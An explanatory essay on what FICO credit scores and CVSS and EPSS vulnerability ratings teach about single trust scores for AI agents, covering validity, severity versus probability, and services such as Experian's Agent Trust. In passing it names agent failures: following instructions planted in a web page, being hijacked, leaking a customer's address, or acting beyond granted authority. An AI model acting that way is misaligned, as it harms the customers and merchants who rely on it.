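# What credit scores and vulnerability severity ratings teach about a single trust score for AI agents

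## Credit scores, vulnerability scores and the idea of scoring AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, for a person or an organization. A trust score is a number meant to show how far others can rely on an agent. Several companies now sell or propose such scores. Two well-known precedents are the FICO score, which US lenders use to rank borrowers, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. Both have been used long enough to show what happens when many people depend on one number.

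When Experian (2026), one of the three big US credit bureaus, announced a service that includes trust scores for agents, it used the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find noise-cancelling headphones before a trip. The agent compares models, picks one from a shop it has never bought from, and sends the order. The shop's checkout system has no history on this agent and a few hundred milliseconds to accept the order, refuse it or ask for more proof. The order might come from an honest assistant, a hijacked one, or a script trying out stolen cards, and all of them can send the same well-formed request. A person at a counter could ask questions, but software needs something it can compare with a threshold, such as a number from an outside rater (whoever computes and issues the score). The shop would then be the relying party, meaning whoever uses a score to decide something.

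Lenders and security teams once had much the same problem, and much the same reason to want a number.

### The credit score

FICO, formerly called Fair Isaac Corporation, writes the statistical model behind the FICO score, but the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold the data. They collect payment records, run the model on them and sell the scores to lenders, who make the lending decisions. Borrowers produce the data by paying or not paying their debts, and they bear the consequences of those decisions.

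The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) explains that the bureaus make no lending decisions. At that time, each of the three had records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts belonging to some 225 million people. The information came from more than 30,000 sources, and no law required them to report. The bureau calculates a score each time a lender asks for one, rather than storing it in the borrower's file. Fair Isaac builds a separate model for each bureau, and the bureaus' records differ, so one person can have three different FICO scores on the same day.

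The most common version of the credit score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk. It ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any of their accounts, typically over the next 18 to 24 months.

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac started the company in 1956 in a San Francisco apartment, with a borrowed computer and $400 each, according to FICO's *From Credit Scoring to Cloud Analytics* (2015). Large retail stores and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s, and most of the biggest banks and card issuers were using it by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve Board. For the first three decades, scoring models were mostly custom-built, each from one lender's own customers and applicants. A lender could learn little from its model about someone who had never borrowed there, and the shop with the headphones is in roughly the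 same position.

General-purpose scores computed entirely from credit bureau records arrived in the late 1980s. The Federal Reserve Board names the MDS Bankruptcy Score, which Management Decision Systems introduced in 1987, and Fair Isaac's Prescore as the first. FICO (2019) acknowledges in its own anniversary account that the 1989 FICO score came later. That score was available at all three bureaus by 1991, and the company attributes its success to a common design, which let lenders use the number with confidence whichever bureau supplied it.

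The same account describes how the company won lenders over. It mailed magnifying glasses to the 20 or 30 largest and invited them to try the score on loans they had already made, offering to pay for the test if the score lost. Nearly all of them ran the test within a year, and the company paid for none. This is the company's own account of its success, so it warrants some skepticism. Still, the offer was only possible because lenders had years of repayment records they could use to check the score before risking any money on it.

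FICO began giving consumers access to their own scores in 2001, twelve years after launch. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from US lenders, had been recommending the score for mortgages since the mid-1990s. By 2007, FICO estimated that its scores played a part in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year.

FICO's main rival came from its suppliers, the three credit bureaus. In March 2006 they launched VantageScore through a company they own in equal shares (VantageScore, 2019). The bureaus said they wanted consistency. CU Times' *Credit Reporting Companies Jointly Develop Uniform Scoring System* (2006) reports that each had been using its own formula, so a consumer could have three different scores. VantageScore applied one model to all three sets of records, so a person's scores would differ only if the data did. Some confusion remained, because the first version ran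 from 501 to 990 and lenders and borrowers now had to know which scale a 700 was on. VantageScore also had to compete with what O'Reilly's *VantageScore*, a chapter in a consumer guide, calls "the entrenched FICO", which the bureaus continued to sell alongside their own score.

### The vulnerability score

In the early 2000s, Cisco, Symantec, Internet Security Systems and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, each ranked software flaws using different measures, so a security team with products from several vendors could not compare the ratings. In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a common method, which became CVSS. People from all four organisations were in the study group that helped to write it.

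NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) set five goals: the system should be open, comprehensive, interoperable, flexible and simple. The council wrote that a closed standard "will not survive", although the FICO score, which used a proprietary model, was by then fifteen years old and successful. The council printed its entire formula in an appendix and recommended finding the system a permanent home.

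That home was the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit network of the teams that organizations call on when an attack happens. CVSS appeared on the US Department of Homeland Security's website on 23 February 2005. By September FIRST was its custodian and was asking organizations around the world to test it, as Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005) records. FIRST still owns the specification. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* dates the versions:

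| Version | Released |
|---|---|
| 1 | February 2005 |
| 2 | June 2007 |
| 3 | June 2015 |
| 3.1 | June 2019 |
| 4.0 | 31 October 2023 |

An old version of a scoring system can stay in use for years after a new one is released. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue that supplies many of the scores people use, kept producing version 2 ratings until July 2022, seven years after version 3 came out.

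Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores run from 0 to 10. Since version 3, scores of 9.0 and above have been rated "critical", a band that version 2 did not have. Raters publish each score with its vector, the list of separate ratings that produced it. Anyone can read the vector, though most users look only at the score, according to FedTech's *Inside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Latest Update*.

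The council sorted those separate ratings into three groups. Base metrics describe intrinsic properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Temporal metrics cover what changes as a flaw ages, such as whether working attack code is circulating or a fix is available. Environmental metrics cover how many of the user organization's machines have the flaw and how much damage an attack on them could do. NIAC wanted the agencies that report and score flaws to supply the base and temporal parts, and every agency that had to fix a flaw to work out the environmental part for itself. Its members considered the environmental figure the final score.

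A scoring method also needs a list of things to rate. For software flaws, that is the CVE list. A CVE is a publicly catalogued vulnerability with an identifier, a description and at least one public reference. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, launched the list in 1999 with 321 records. Over 400 organizations in 40 countries now write the records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as a separate program in 2005. The CVE list feeds the NVD, as the CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship* explains, and NIST's analysts add information to the records.

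NIST's staff supply only part of each severity score. According to the NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, they rate the base metrics and give users a calculator for the rest, because they cannot know what is on a user's network. If a vendor announces a flaw without giving any details, the staff assume the worst and record a 10.0, so that score can reflect either a catastrophic flaw or a lack of information.

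NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analyzed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has listed every CVE but promptly added details only to those it considers most important. It also no longer routinely scores a flaw's severity if the organization that submitted the flaw has already done so. For many flaws, the only score therefore comes from that organization, which can be the company that made the product.

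Part of the surge comes from AI-assisted research, which finds flaws faster than people did. More than 67,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*), but the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In 2025 the CVE list nearly lost its US government funding before a last-minute reprieve, and critics called it a single point of failure. FICO supports itself by selling scores, whereas vulnerability ratings depend on a public catalogue that somebody has to keep paying for.

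### What "trust" in an agent covers

The shop in the example has more than one thing to find out about the agent, and a single word tends to hide this.

Identity covers which agent this is, who runs it and which person is behind it. Authority covers what the agent is allowed to do. For example, a customer may have allowed it to spend up to $300 on headphones this week and nothing else. Conduct covers how the agent behaves while working, such as whether it orders what the customer asked for, keeps the customer's address private and ignores new instructions planted in a web page.

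An agent can easily be trustworthy in one respect but not another. One with a verified owner and a valid spending limit can still fall for a fake listing, and a thief who steals credentials can take control of an agent with a spotless record.

Much of the current work on agent commerce deals with identity and authority. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, sets out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Every agent needs a verifiable identity, every transaction needs a defined scope of authorization, and every action must be traceable to a real person who can withdraw permission. Meeting these requirements would establish who is responsible for a bad purchase, but the shop would still have little idea how likely one is.

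An agent's identity, authority and conduct are best rated separately, because in a single blended score a good record can outweigh a missing permission. Identity and authority have yes-or-no answers, which software can check cryptographically at the moment of sale. Conduct has to be forecast from past behaviour, and scores are designed for forecasting. The Federal Reserve Board contrasts two ways of judging a loan. A loan officer often works with hurdles, and an application that fails one may go no further. In a scoring system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for a borrower with a short credit history and a perfect payment record, but it would make little sense for an agent that has made a thousand purchases without a problem and has no permission to make this one.

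### Scores, certificates and identity checks

An identity check establishes that a party is who it claims to be, and nothing about its character. The padlock in a web browser is the everyday case. Shikiar credits it with giving shoppers a reason to hand a card number to a stranger's website, and it did help, but a crooked shop can have a padlock too. (The file behind the padlock goes by the name of "digital certificate", which is unfortunate, because it mainly does the job of an identity check.)

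A certificate in the ordinary sense is a statement by a named body that something met a written standard on a certain date. The result is pass or fail, and whoever wrote the standard has already decided what is good enough. Readers can judge what the certificate is worth by reading the standard.

With a score, the relying party makes that decision. The Federal Reserve Board points out that no universal cut-off separates good borrowers from bad ones; each lender picks its own, according to how much risk it wants to carry. A score can also change from day to day as new evidence comes in, whereas a certificate stands until it expires or its issuer withdraws it. This flexibility is most of the attraction for a merchant, who could accept a $20 order and hold a $2,000 one from an agent with the same score. But the merchant has to understand the score well enough to choose a sensible threshold.

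Critics have made four complaints about both older ratings, and each raises a question about any score for agents. Can the people who use the score, or are affected by it, find out how the rater arrived at it? Can someone improve the score without improving what it is supposed to measure? Does the same score mean the same thing in a setting the rater knows nothing about? Once laws, contracts and software require the score, can anyone still replace it with a better one?

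## What each number claims to measure

FICO and CVSS scores make different kinds of claim, though people tend to read both as measures of danger. A FICO score forecasts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on a debt, and a lender who waits two years can find out how good the forecast was. A CVSS score rates how bad a software flaw would be if someone exploited it. Waiting to see whether anyone does can't test that rating, because a flaw that nobody attacks may still deserve a 9.8 out of 10.

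Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period. Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if exploited, however likely that is. Risk combines the two for a particular person or organization, usually as the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause them. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 are equal risks ($1,000 each on average), but the first loss is far more severe. A catastrophic flaw in a program poses no risk to a company that does not run it.

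A score is valid if it tracks the outcome people use it to predict, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. A bathroom scale, for example, is a good guide to weight but a bad one to fitness. A score is reliable if different raters give the same thing the same score, though they may all be measuring the wrong thing. CVSS has trouble with reliability as well as validity.

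### From odds to a credit score

A credit-scoring model starts by estimating a probability, which lenders usually restate as odds: the number of borrowers who will repay for each one who will not. At odds of 30 to 1, one borrower in 31 goes bad, or about 3.2%. Odds are awkward to work with because they can run from below 1 into the thousands, so the designers of a score squeeze them onto a short scale with a logarithm:

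score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the odds adds about 0.693 to ln(odds), whatever the borrower's starting odds. A designer therefore needs to choose only how many points double the odds and which odds one reference score represents.

On a scale where 600 means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds, the factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85. The natural logarithm of 30 is about 3.40, so 600 = offset + 28.85 × 3.40, which makes the offset about 501.9. The score for any odds is then 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds).

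| Score | Odds of repayment | Share expected to default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 700 | 960 to 1 | 0.1% |

This scale is only an illustration. FICO's own scaling is proprietary, so the table can't be used to find the default rate for a real FICO score of 700.

Equal steps in points are not equal steps in defaults. On this scale, moving from 580 to 600 means about 30 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans, while moving from 640 to 660 means about four fewer. Lenders can live with that because odds convert directly into money. A lender that earns $200 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a bad one breaks even at 30 to 1, so its cut-off here would be 600, and a lender with fatter margins could go lower. (The odds at a given score drift with the economy, so lenders have to keep checking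 them against their own accounts. The ranking of borrowers tends to hold up better than the exact odds.)

### How CVSS arrives at 9.8

CVSS version 3.1 instead has a rater answer eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw, then converts the answers into numbers to produce a score. The flaw in this example is nearly as severe as possible. An attacker can reach it over the internet at will, without an account and without tricking anyone into clicking. A successful attack lets the attacker read everything (total loss of confidentiality), change everything (total loss of integrity) and shut everything down (total loss of availability).

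| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality loss | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | High | 0.56 |
| Availability loss | High | 0.56 |

The eighth question, scope, asks whether an attack can spread beyond the authority of the vulnerable component. Here the answer is no. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* then gives two sub-scores:

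Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

They add up to 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the base score is 9.8, well inside the critical band.

Changing one answer at a time shows how the weights work. If the victim has to click on something, the value for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. If the attacker has to touch the machine, the value for attack vector falls to 0.2 and the score falls to 6.8, which is only "medium", even though the damage would be just as complete. If the attack can spread beyond the component, a different impact formula applies, with one term raised to the 15th power. The system then multiplies the new total by 1.08 and caps the result at 10, which is the score this flaw gets.

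In a vulnerability severity rating, "exploitability" measures how easy an attack would be. The name is unfortunate because it sounds like a probability. The calculation doesn't include a count of real attacks, and many easy attacks never happen because nobody has a reason to carry them out.

### Where the weights came from

The specification does not explain why low attack complexity is worth 0.77 or why the equation raises one term to the 15th power, as Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. According to their paper, in 2014 and 2015 members of the FIRST committee that maintains CVSS took a set of real flaws, wrote down the vector for each, and labelled each one low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every vector in the score range for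 its label.

The contracted mathematicians could not find an equation that scored every vector within its range, so the specification allows an "acceptable deviation" of half a point. The experts had also used five labels for a scale with four bands above zero, which left the mathematicians to decide where the in-between flaws belonged. The committee spot-checked the equation on vectors it had not labelled and was satisfied, but it never published enough data for anyone to repeat the work.

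Mell and colleagues ran their own check on the 66 vectors that account for 90% of the flaws in the NVD. They asked 12 experts from the same committee to compare the vectors in pairs, judging which was worse and whether it was much worse. They merged the 12 rankings with a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fitted the merged ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and only one of the 66 vectors was in the wrong band. More than 2,400 other possible vectors remain untested.

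This is good evidence that the equation reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it, but the study did not set out to test whether those opinions are right and provides no evidence that they are. A lender would be unlikely to accept a credit model that had been checked only by asking loan officers whether its scores looked sensible.

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute made the best-known case against the formula in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and returned to it in a 2021 article. Their objection is partly mathematical. The answers a rater gives are ordinal, so "high" is worse than "low", but nobody can say by how much, and adding them is as meaningless as adding a first place to a third place. CVSS assigns numbers to these answers, then multiplies and adds them, which sets how much unrelated factors count relative to each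 other. For example, going from low to high attack complexity cuts the exploitability sub-score by 43%, and requiring a click cuts it by 27%, but nobody has published a reason for either figure.

Spring, the critic, is also the second author of the study that tested the equation and offered a narrow defence of it. Mell and colleagues agree that "such math is invalid in most cases" but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. On those terms, a 9.8 is worse than a 4.9 but not twice as bad. The defence does not cover a security team that averages the scores across its network, or multiplies a score by a probability and calls the result risk.

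Version 4.0 drops the equation. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that its designers grouped about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets. Experts then ranked the sets by severity, and a flaw's score depends mainly on which set it falls into. This resolves much of the mathematical complaint, because experts can reasonably use ordinal answers to rank severity. The scores still come from judgement, not from counts of attacks. If a user supplies no information about current threats or their own network, version 4.0 assumes the worst on both. The default score is therefore a worst case, and users have to supply that information to get a lower one.

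### Severity and risk

The Software Engineering Institute's researchers also argued in 2018 that too many organizations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says that CVSS scores indicate how severe a vulnerability is relative to others, assuming a reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software. The v3.1 user guide warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* adds that a score gets closer to a risk estimate only as users fill in the threat and environmental parts. NIAC took a similar view in 2004, when it treated the environmental score as the final score.

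*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) quotes a US government security protocol that tells organizations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first, which is a question about risk. FIRST can fairly say that nobody should blame a severity score for failing to predict attacks. But a company that patches everything above 7 is in effect predicting which flaws will be attacked, and it needs to know how accurate those predictions are.

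### Credit scores against repayment

Credit scores are easier to test this way because they forecast repayment, which lenders routinely record. FICO's magnifying-glass offer in the late 1980s was a kind of validity test that each lender ran on its own old loans.

The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress was more independent. Its economists reviewed earlier studies and public comments, and built their own scoring model to study how it worked. They examined three models in all. The scores were "highly predictive of future payment performance", and low scores were strongly associated with later delinquency, according to KDnuggets' 2007 summary, *Patterns in credit payment histories*. The report also found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than non-Hispanic whites, but concluded that the models were not biased against any demographic group.

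That conclusion was disputed. When the economists published a journal version, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, the same journal ran a response by Calvin Bradford listing flaws in the study. Validity in the sense used here also does not settle whether a score is fair. A score can predict well and still pass on the effects of past discrimination, because people whom lenders treated badly may have worse payment records as a result.

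*The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (2013), by Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, studies a large auto finance company that adopted automated scoring. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, about half from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. Scoring therefore helped the lender and some borrowers, at least those with good scores.

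Scoring also narrowed the differences in profit between dealerships. The researchers think the score replaced local knowledge, which some dealerships had more of than others. This evidence comes from one company in one market, and profit to a lender is not the same as benefit to society. Still, it directly demonstrates the benefit that a shop with no history on its customers hopes to get from a score.

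### CVSS scores against attacks

The natural outcome to compare with a CVSS score is whether anyone exploited the flaw. Allodi and Massacci compared 49,599 flaws in the NVD with the 1,277 that the security company Symantec had detected in real viruses and network attacks. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| CVSS score | Flaws in the NVD | Seen in real attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
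| 9 and above | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Between 6 and 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The score does carry some information, since flaws in the top band were about seven times as likely to have been exploited as those in the bottom band. But more than nine in ten top-band flaws never showed up in an attack, and about half of the flaws that did had scores below 9. When the researchers treated any score of 6 or more as a prediction of exploitation, they caught 79% of the exploited flaws but also wrongly flagged 56% of the unexploited ones.

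Raw counts can mislead because Symantec may not notice attacks on old or obscure software. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) therefore uses the method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. A case-control study compares people who fell ill with similar people who did not, to see whether their past exposure differed. Here the cases were exploited flaws, the controls were flaws with similar characteristics, and the exposure was a high CVSS score.

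In the preprint, patching by CVSS score alone was expected to reduce risk by about 3%. Adding information about whether working attack code existed, or was on sale in criminal markets, raised the reduction to as much as 60%. Around three-quarters of the flaws in criminals' ready-made attack kits appeared in real attacks, and Allodi and Massacci compare the benefit of patching those flaws to that of wearing a seat belt. However, the study used Symantec data that missed attacks by skilled individuals on particular companies and recorded only whether an attack had occurred, not how often. The scores also predate CVSS version 3.

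*99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (Heaton, 2026) compares severity scores with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of flaws confirmed to have been exploited. As of October 2026, 626 of the 54,012 flaws with scores of 9.0 or higher (1.2%) were in the catalogue. That is between two and three times the rate for all 400,837 flaws in the dataset, so the score again gives some information about which flaws are exploited.

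Heaton also looked at the scores of all 1,733 flaws in the catalogue:

| CVSS score | Known exploited flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 to 10.0 | 626 | 36.1% |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | 919 | 53.0% |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | 183 | 10.6% |
| Below 4.0 | 5 | 0.3% |

A company that patched only flaws scored 7 or higher would have left 188 of them unpatched, about one in nine. The number was probably higher when companies had to decide, because these are current scores and raters tend to raise a score once attacks become known. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, originally scored 5.0.

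These numbers come from a small advisory firm using its own product, and the firm has already corrected them once, after finding that about 180,000 records were missing. The correction lowered the share of critical flaws with known exploitation from 2.8% to 1.2%, which strengthened the main point. The firm also found that flaws requiring no privileges or no user interaction were more likely to be exploited, as expected from CVSS. Attack complexity made almost no difference, although it is one of the heavier weights in the exploitability formula. These last two findings rest on only 79 exploited flaws with full vectors.

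The 8.7% and 1.2% figures are based on different outcomes, detection by Symantec and listing in a government catalogue of confirmed cases, so the drop between them is not evidence that attackers lost interest in critical flaws. A validity figure means little unless the reader knows which outcome it refers to.

### A score trained on attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days, which makes it roughly the equivalent of FICO for software flaws. Work on it began in 2018, its designers presented a paper on it at the Black Hat security conference in 2019, and a group at FIRST took it up in 2020. FIRST has published daily scores since January 2021. It also owns CVSS, and EPSS is the number people most often recommend using alongside CVSS.

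According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, partner organizations supply dated records of attacks from intrusion sensors, software on users' machines and honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers). The modellers combine these records with what was publicly known about each flaw at the time, such as whether attack code had appeared. A machine-learning system then works out which facts tend to come before attacks, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each fact should count.

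To check the result, the modellers train the system on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then compare its forecasts with the attacks of the following two months. This works only because they record when each fact became known. Without those dates, information from after an attack could leak into the forecast of it, and the model would look much better than it was.

Three measures are used to compare rules for choosing which flaws to patch. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that were attacked. The table combines FIRST's figures for October 2023 with those in *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that now produces EPSS scores.

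| Rule | Date | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 10% or higher | October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS 7 or higher | March 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to similar coverage | March 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

As a baseline, a team that fixed a random 57.4% of flaws in October 2023 would have caught about 57% of the attacked ones, with an efficiency just under 3%. The CVSS rule did better, but not by much for a rule that prioritized more than half of all flaws. In the 2025 comparison, EPSS caught about as many attacked flaws with less than an eighth of the work.

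The comparisons are a little unfair to CVSS, because EPSS is trained on the outcome they measure and CVSS was never meant to predict it. EPSS's developers also ran the comparisons. But the gap is very large, and neither point seems likely to explain most of it.

The current version of EPSS is the fifth, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* scheduled for release on 15 June 2026. It covers more than 318,000 CVEs. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure of how well a model ranks attacked flaws above the rest. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0. Updates matter because attackers change their habits. According to Empirical Security, version 3's accuracy fell slightly over its two years in service, and detecting that decline required a steady supply of new outcomes to check it against.

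EPSS counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed, and sensors can report only the attacks they recognize. Counting attempts gives a much larger number than counting confirmed cases. The model's data show attempts against around 12,000 flaws every month, while the KEV catalogue lists 1,733 confirmed cases in total. EPSS also estimates the probability of an attack somewhere in the world, not on a particular company, and doesn't estimate the damage. FIRST declines to recommend a cut-off because organizations differ in how much risk they can tolerate and how many people they have to fix flaws.

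Security teams use several numbers together. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What vulnerability prioritization looks like when KEV, EPSS, and CVSS disagree*, Joye Purser, a security executive at the data protection company Cohesity, gave a typical order of priority, with known exploitation first, then EPSS, then CVSS, adjusted for how exposed and important the machine is. A lower-severity flaw in an exposed login system may be more urgent than a critical one on an isolated machine. Multiplying EPSS by CVSS to get a single risk number would not mean much, because a CVSS score is a place in a ranking, not an amount of loss.

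### What an agent score would have to predict

EPSS exists because sensors record attacks with dates, and credit scores work because lenders record missed payments. A trust score for AI agents that is presented as a forecast likewise needs a defined failure, a set period, and someone to record whether the failure happened in that period.

Choosing which failure to measure is hard because people care about different failures. The headphone shop would probably pick a chargeback, where a bank takes back a payment after the customer disputes it, perhaps within 90 days. The customer would care more about getting the wrong headphones or having a home address leaked, and many such failures never lead to a chargeback. A company that lets an agent use its email would worry about unauthorized messages. A rater that wants a single number has to weight these failures, and without outcome data the weights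 will come from expert judgement, as they did for CVSS.

An agent's rating can change greatly with the period it covers, a problem that credit scoring mostly avoids. A borrower either falls seriously behind in the next two years or does not, but an agent might place 1,000 orders a day. If its odds of handling an order properly were 960 to 1, which would earn it a 700 on the illustrative scale above, it would still get about one order wrong every day. A rater who counts by the order could correctly call that agent very unlikely to fail, while one who counts by the month could correctly call it almost certain to fail at least once.

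Some outcomes will also be missing. A shop that turns an agent away never learns whether the order was honest, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If most shops follow the same score, agents with low scores will have few chances to show that the score is wrong.

A rater could grade how much damage an agent could do with the access it has, without forecasting whether it will do any. That would be a severity score, useful like CVSS as long as nobody took it for a probability. A merchant offered an agent with a score of 700 would still need to ask whether the number predicts a failure and, if so, which one, over how many orders or days, and whose records the rater checked it against.

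## Agent trust scores now on offer

A relying party may find plenty of evidence about an unfamiliar agent but no way to compare it. One marketplace gives the agent 4.8 stars, another reports that it finishes 92% of its jobs, and a third ranks it in the top ten. *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft standard by the group Hashgraph Online, gives these examples and argues that such figures mean little until someone puts them on one scale. If an agent's reputation stays inside one marketplace, even a good agent also starts from zero when it moves to another.

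Software also has to decide quickly, which leaves no time to study an audit report. DataDome, a bot-detection company, claims to read an agent's session with a shop in under two milliseconds (Rijo, 2026, *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*).

Without a common format, each pair of firms must also agree on one. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) counts the agreements needed in mobile networks, where one vendor's agent may depend on another vendor's tool. Since n vendors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, five vendors need ten separate agreements, but only five implementations if each adopts the same standard. Twenty vendors need 190 agreements, or 20 implementations of a shared standard.

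Sharma and colleagues, who all work at Ericsson, also describe what can happen without a common format. A vendor notices that its tool has started recommending bad settings and restricts it on its own systems. Another vendor's agents keep using the tool without restrictions because nobody has told them about the problem.

These are good arguments, but they support a shared format more strongly than a single number. A standard message can carry five numbers as easily as one, and software can check all five almost as fast. A single number mainly saves human effort. Somebody at the shop has to choose the thresholds, explain them to managers and write them into contracts, and one threshold is much easier to manage than ten. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this reason for adding a total to its ten separate scores, saying that it is difficult to compare ten numbers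 across many agents.

### A credit bureau's registry

Experian's Agent Trust service first links the agent to a verified consumer and that person's devices. It then issues a transaction token that confirms the identity and includes a fraud risk rating. A separate registry scores agents on their behaviour and other risk signals, which Experian calls "dynamic trust scoring".

Three partners joined at the launch in April 2026. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm that an agent is legitimate and authorised to act for a customer. Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of web traffic, enforces the checks before a request reaches the merchant. Skyfire supplies a standard way to package information about an agent and pass it between platforms. DataDome joined in October to monitor behaviour. Fastly, another network company, had already taken responsibility for "intent" in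 July, and Rijo asks which firm does what.

Most of this checks identity and authority. Only the registry score resembles a credit score. Experian announced it without giving its scale, its formula or the failure it is supposed to predict, so a merchant can't tell from the announcement whether the score is a probability, a ranking or something else.

Experian may still be better placed than most raters to produce a valid score. It already sells fraud prevention products, which it says save clients $15–19 billion a year, so it presumably hears from many of those clients when a transaction turns out to be fraudulent. Their reports could give it the outcome data that agent scores generally lack, at least for fraud. They would contain much less information about an agent that buys the wrong headphones by mistake.

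### Formats for competing raters

Experian could also publish its scores in a format designed by Chris Hood of the company Nomotic, who invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion by name to do so. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes a trust score modeled on the credit bureaus for AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents. An agent's permanent identifier takes the place of a Social Security number, and signed records of its actions take the place of a payment history. Each rater chooses its own formula and may keep it private, as FICO does.

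The format, known as AGTP-TRUST, uses scores from 0 to 1, where 0 means no trust, 0.5 means too little evidence to judge, and 1 is an ideal that raters should rarely award. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60. The rater signs each score together with the time it was computed, so nobody can alter it or pass off an old score as new.

Hood also recommends how recent a score should be. A day-old score is good enough for an agent that only reads information, but a score used for a purchase should be no more than 30 seconds old. Raters should refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. At that minimum rate, a score would be fresh enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time, so in practice raters would have to refresh scores much more often.

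Each rater decides what the values between 0 and 1 mean, apart from the midpoint. Scores of 0.8 from two raters may therefore describe very different agents, and Hood accepts that raters can legitimately give the same agent different scores. This loses much of the easy comparison that a single number is supposed to offer. The 1989 FICO score succeeded with the opposite approach, using a common design across the three bureaus.

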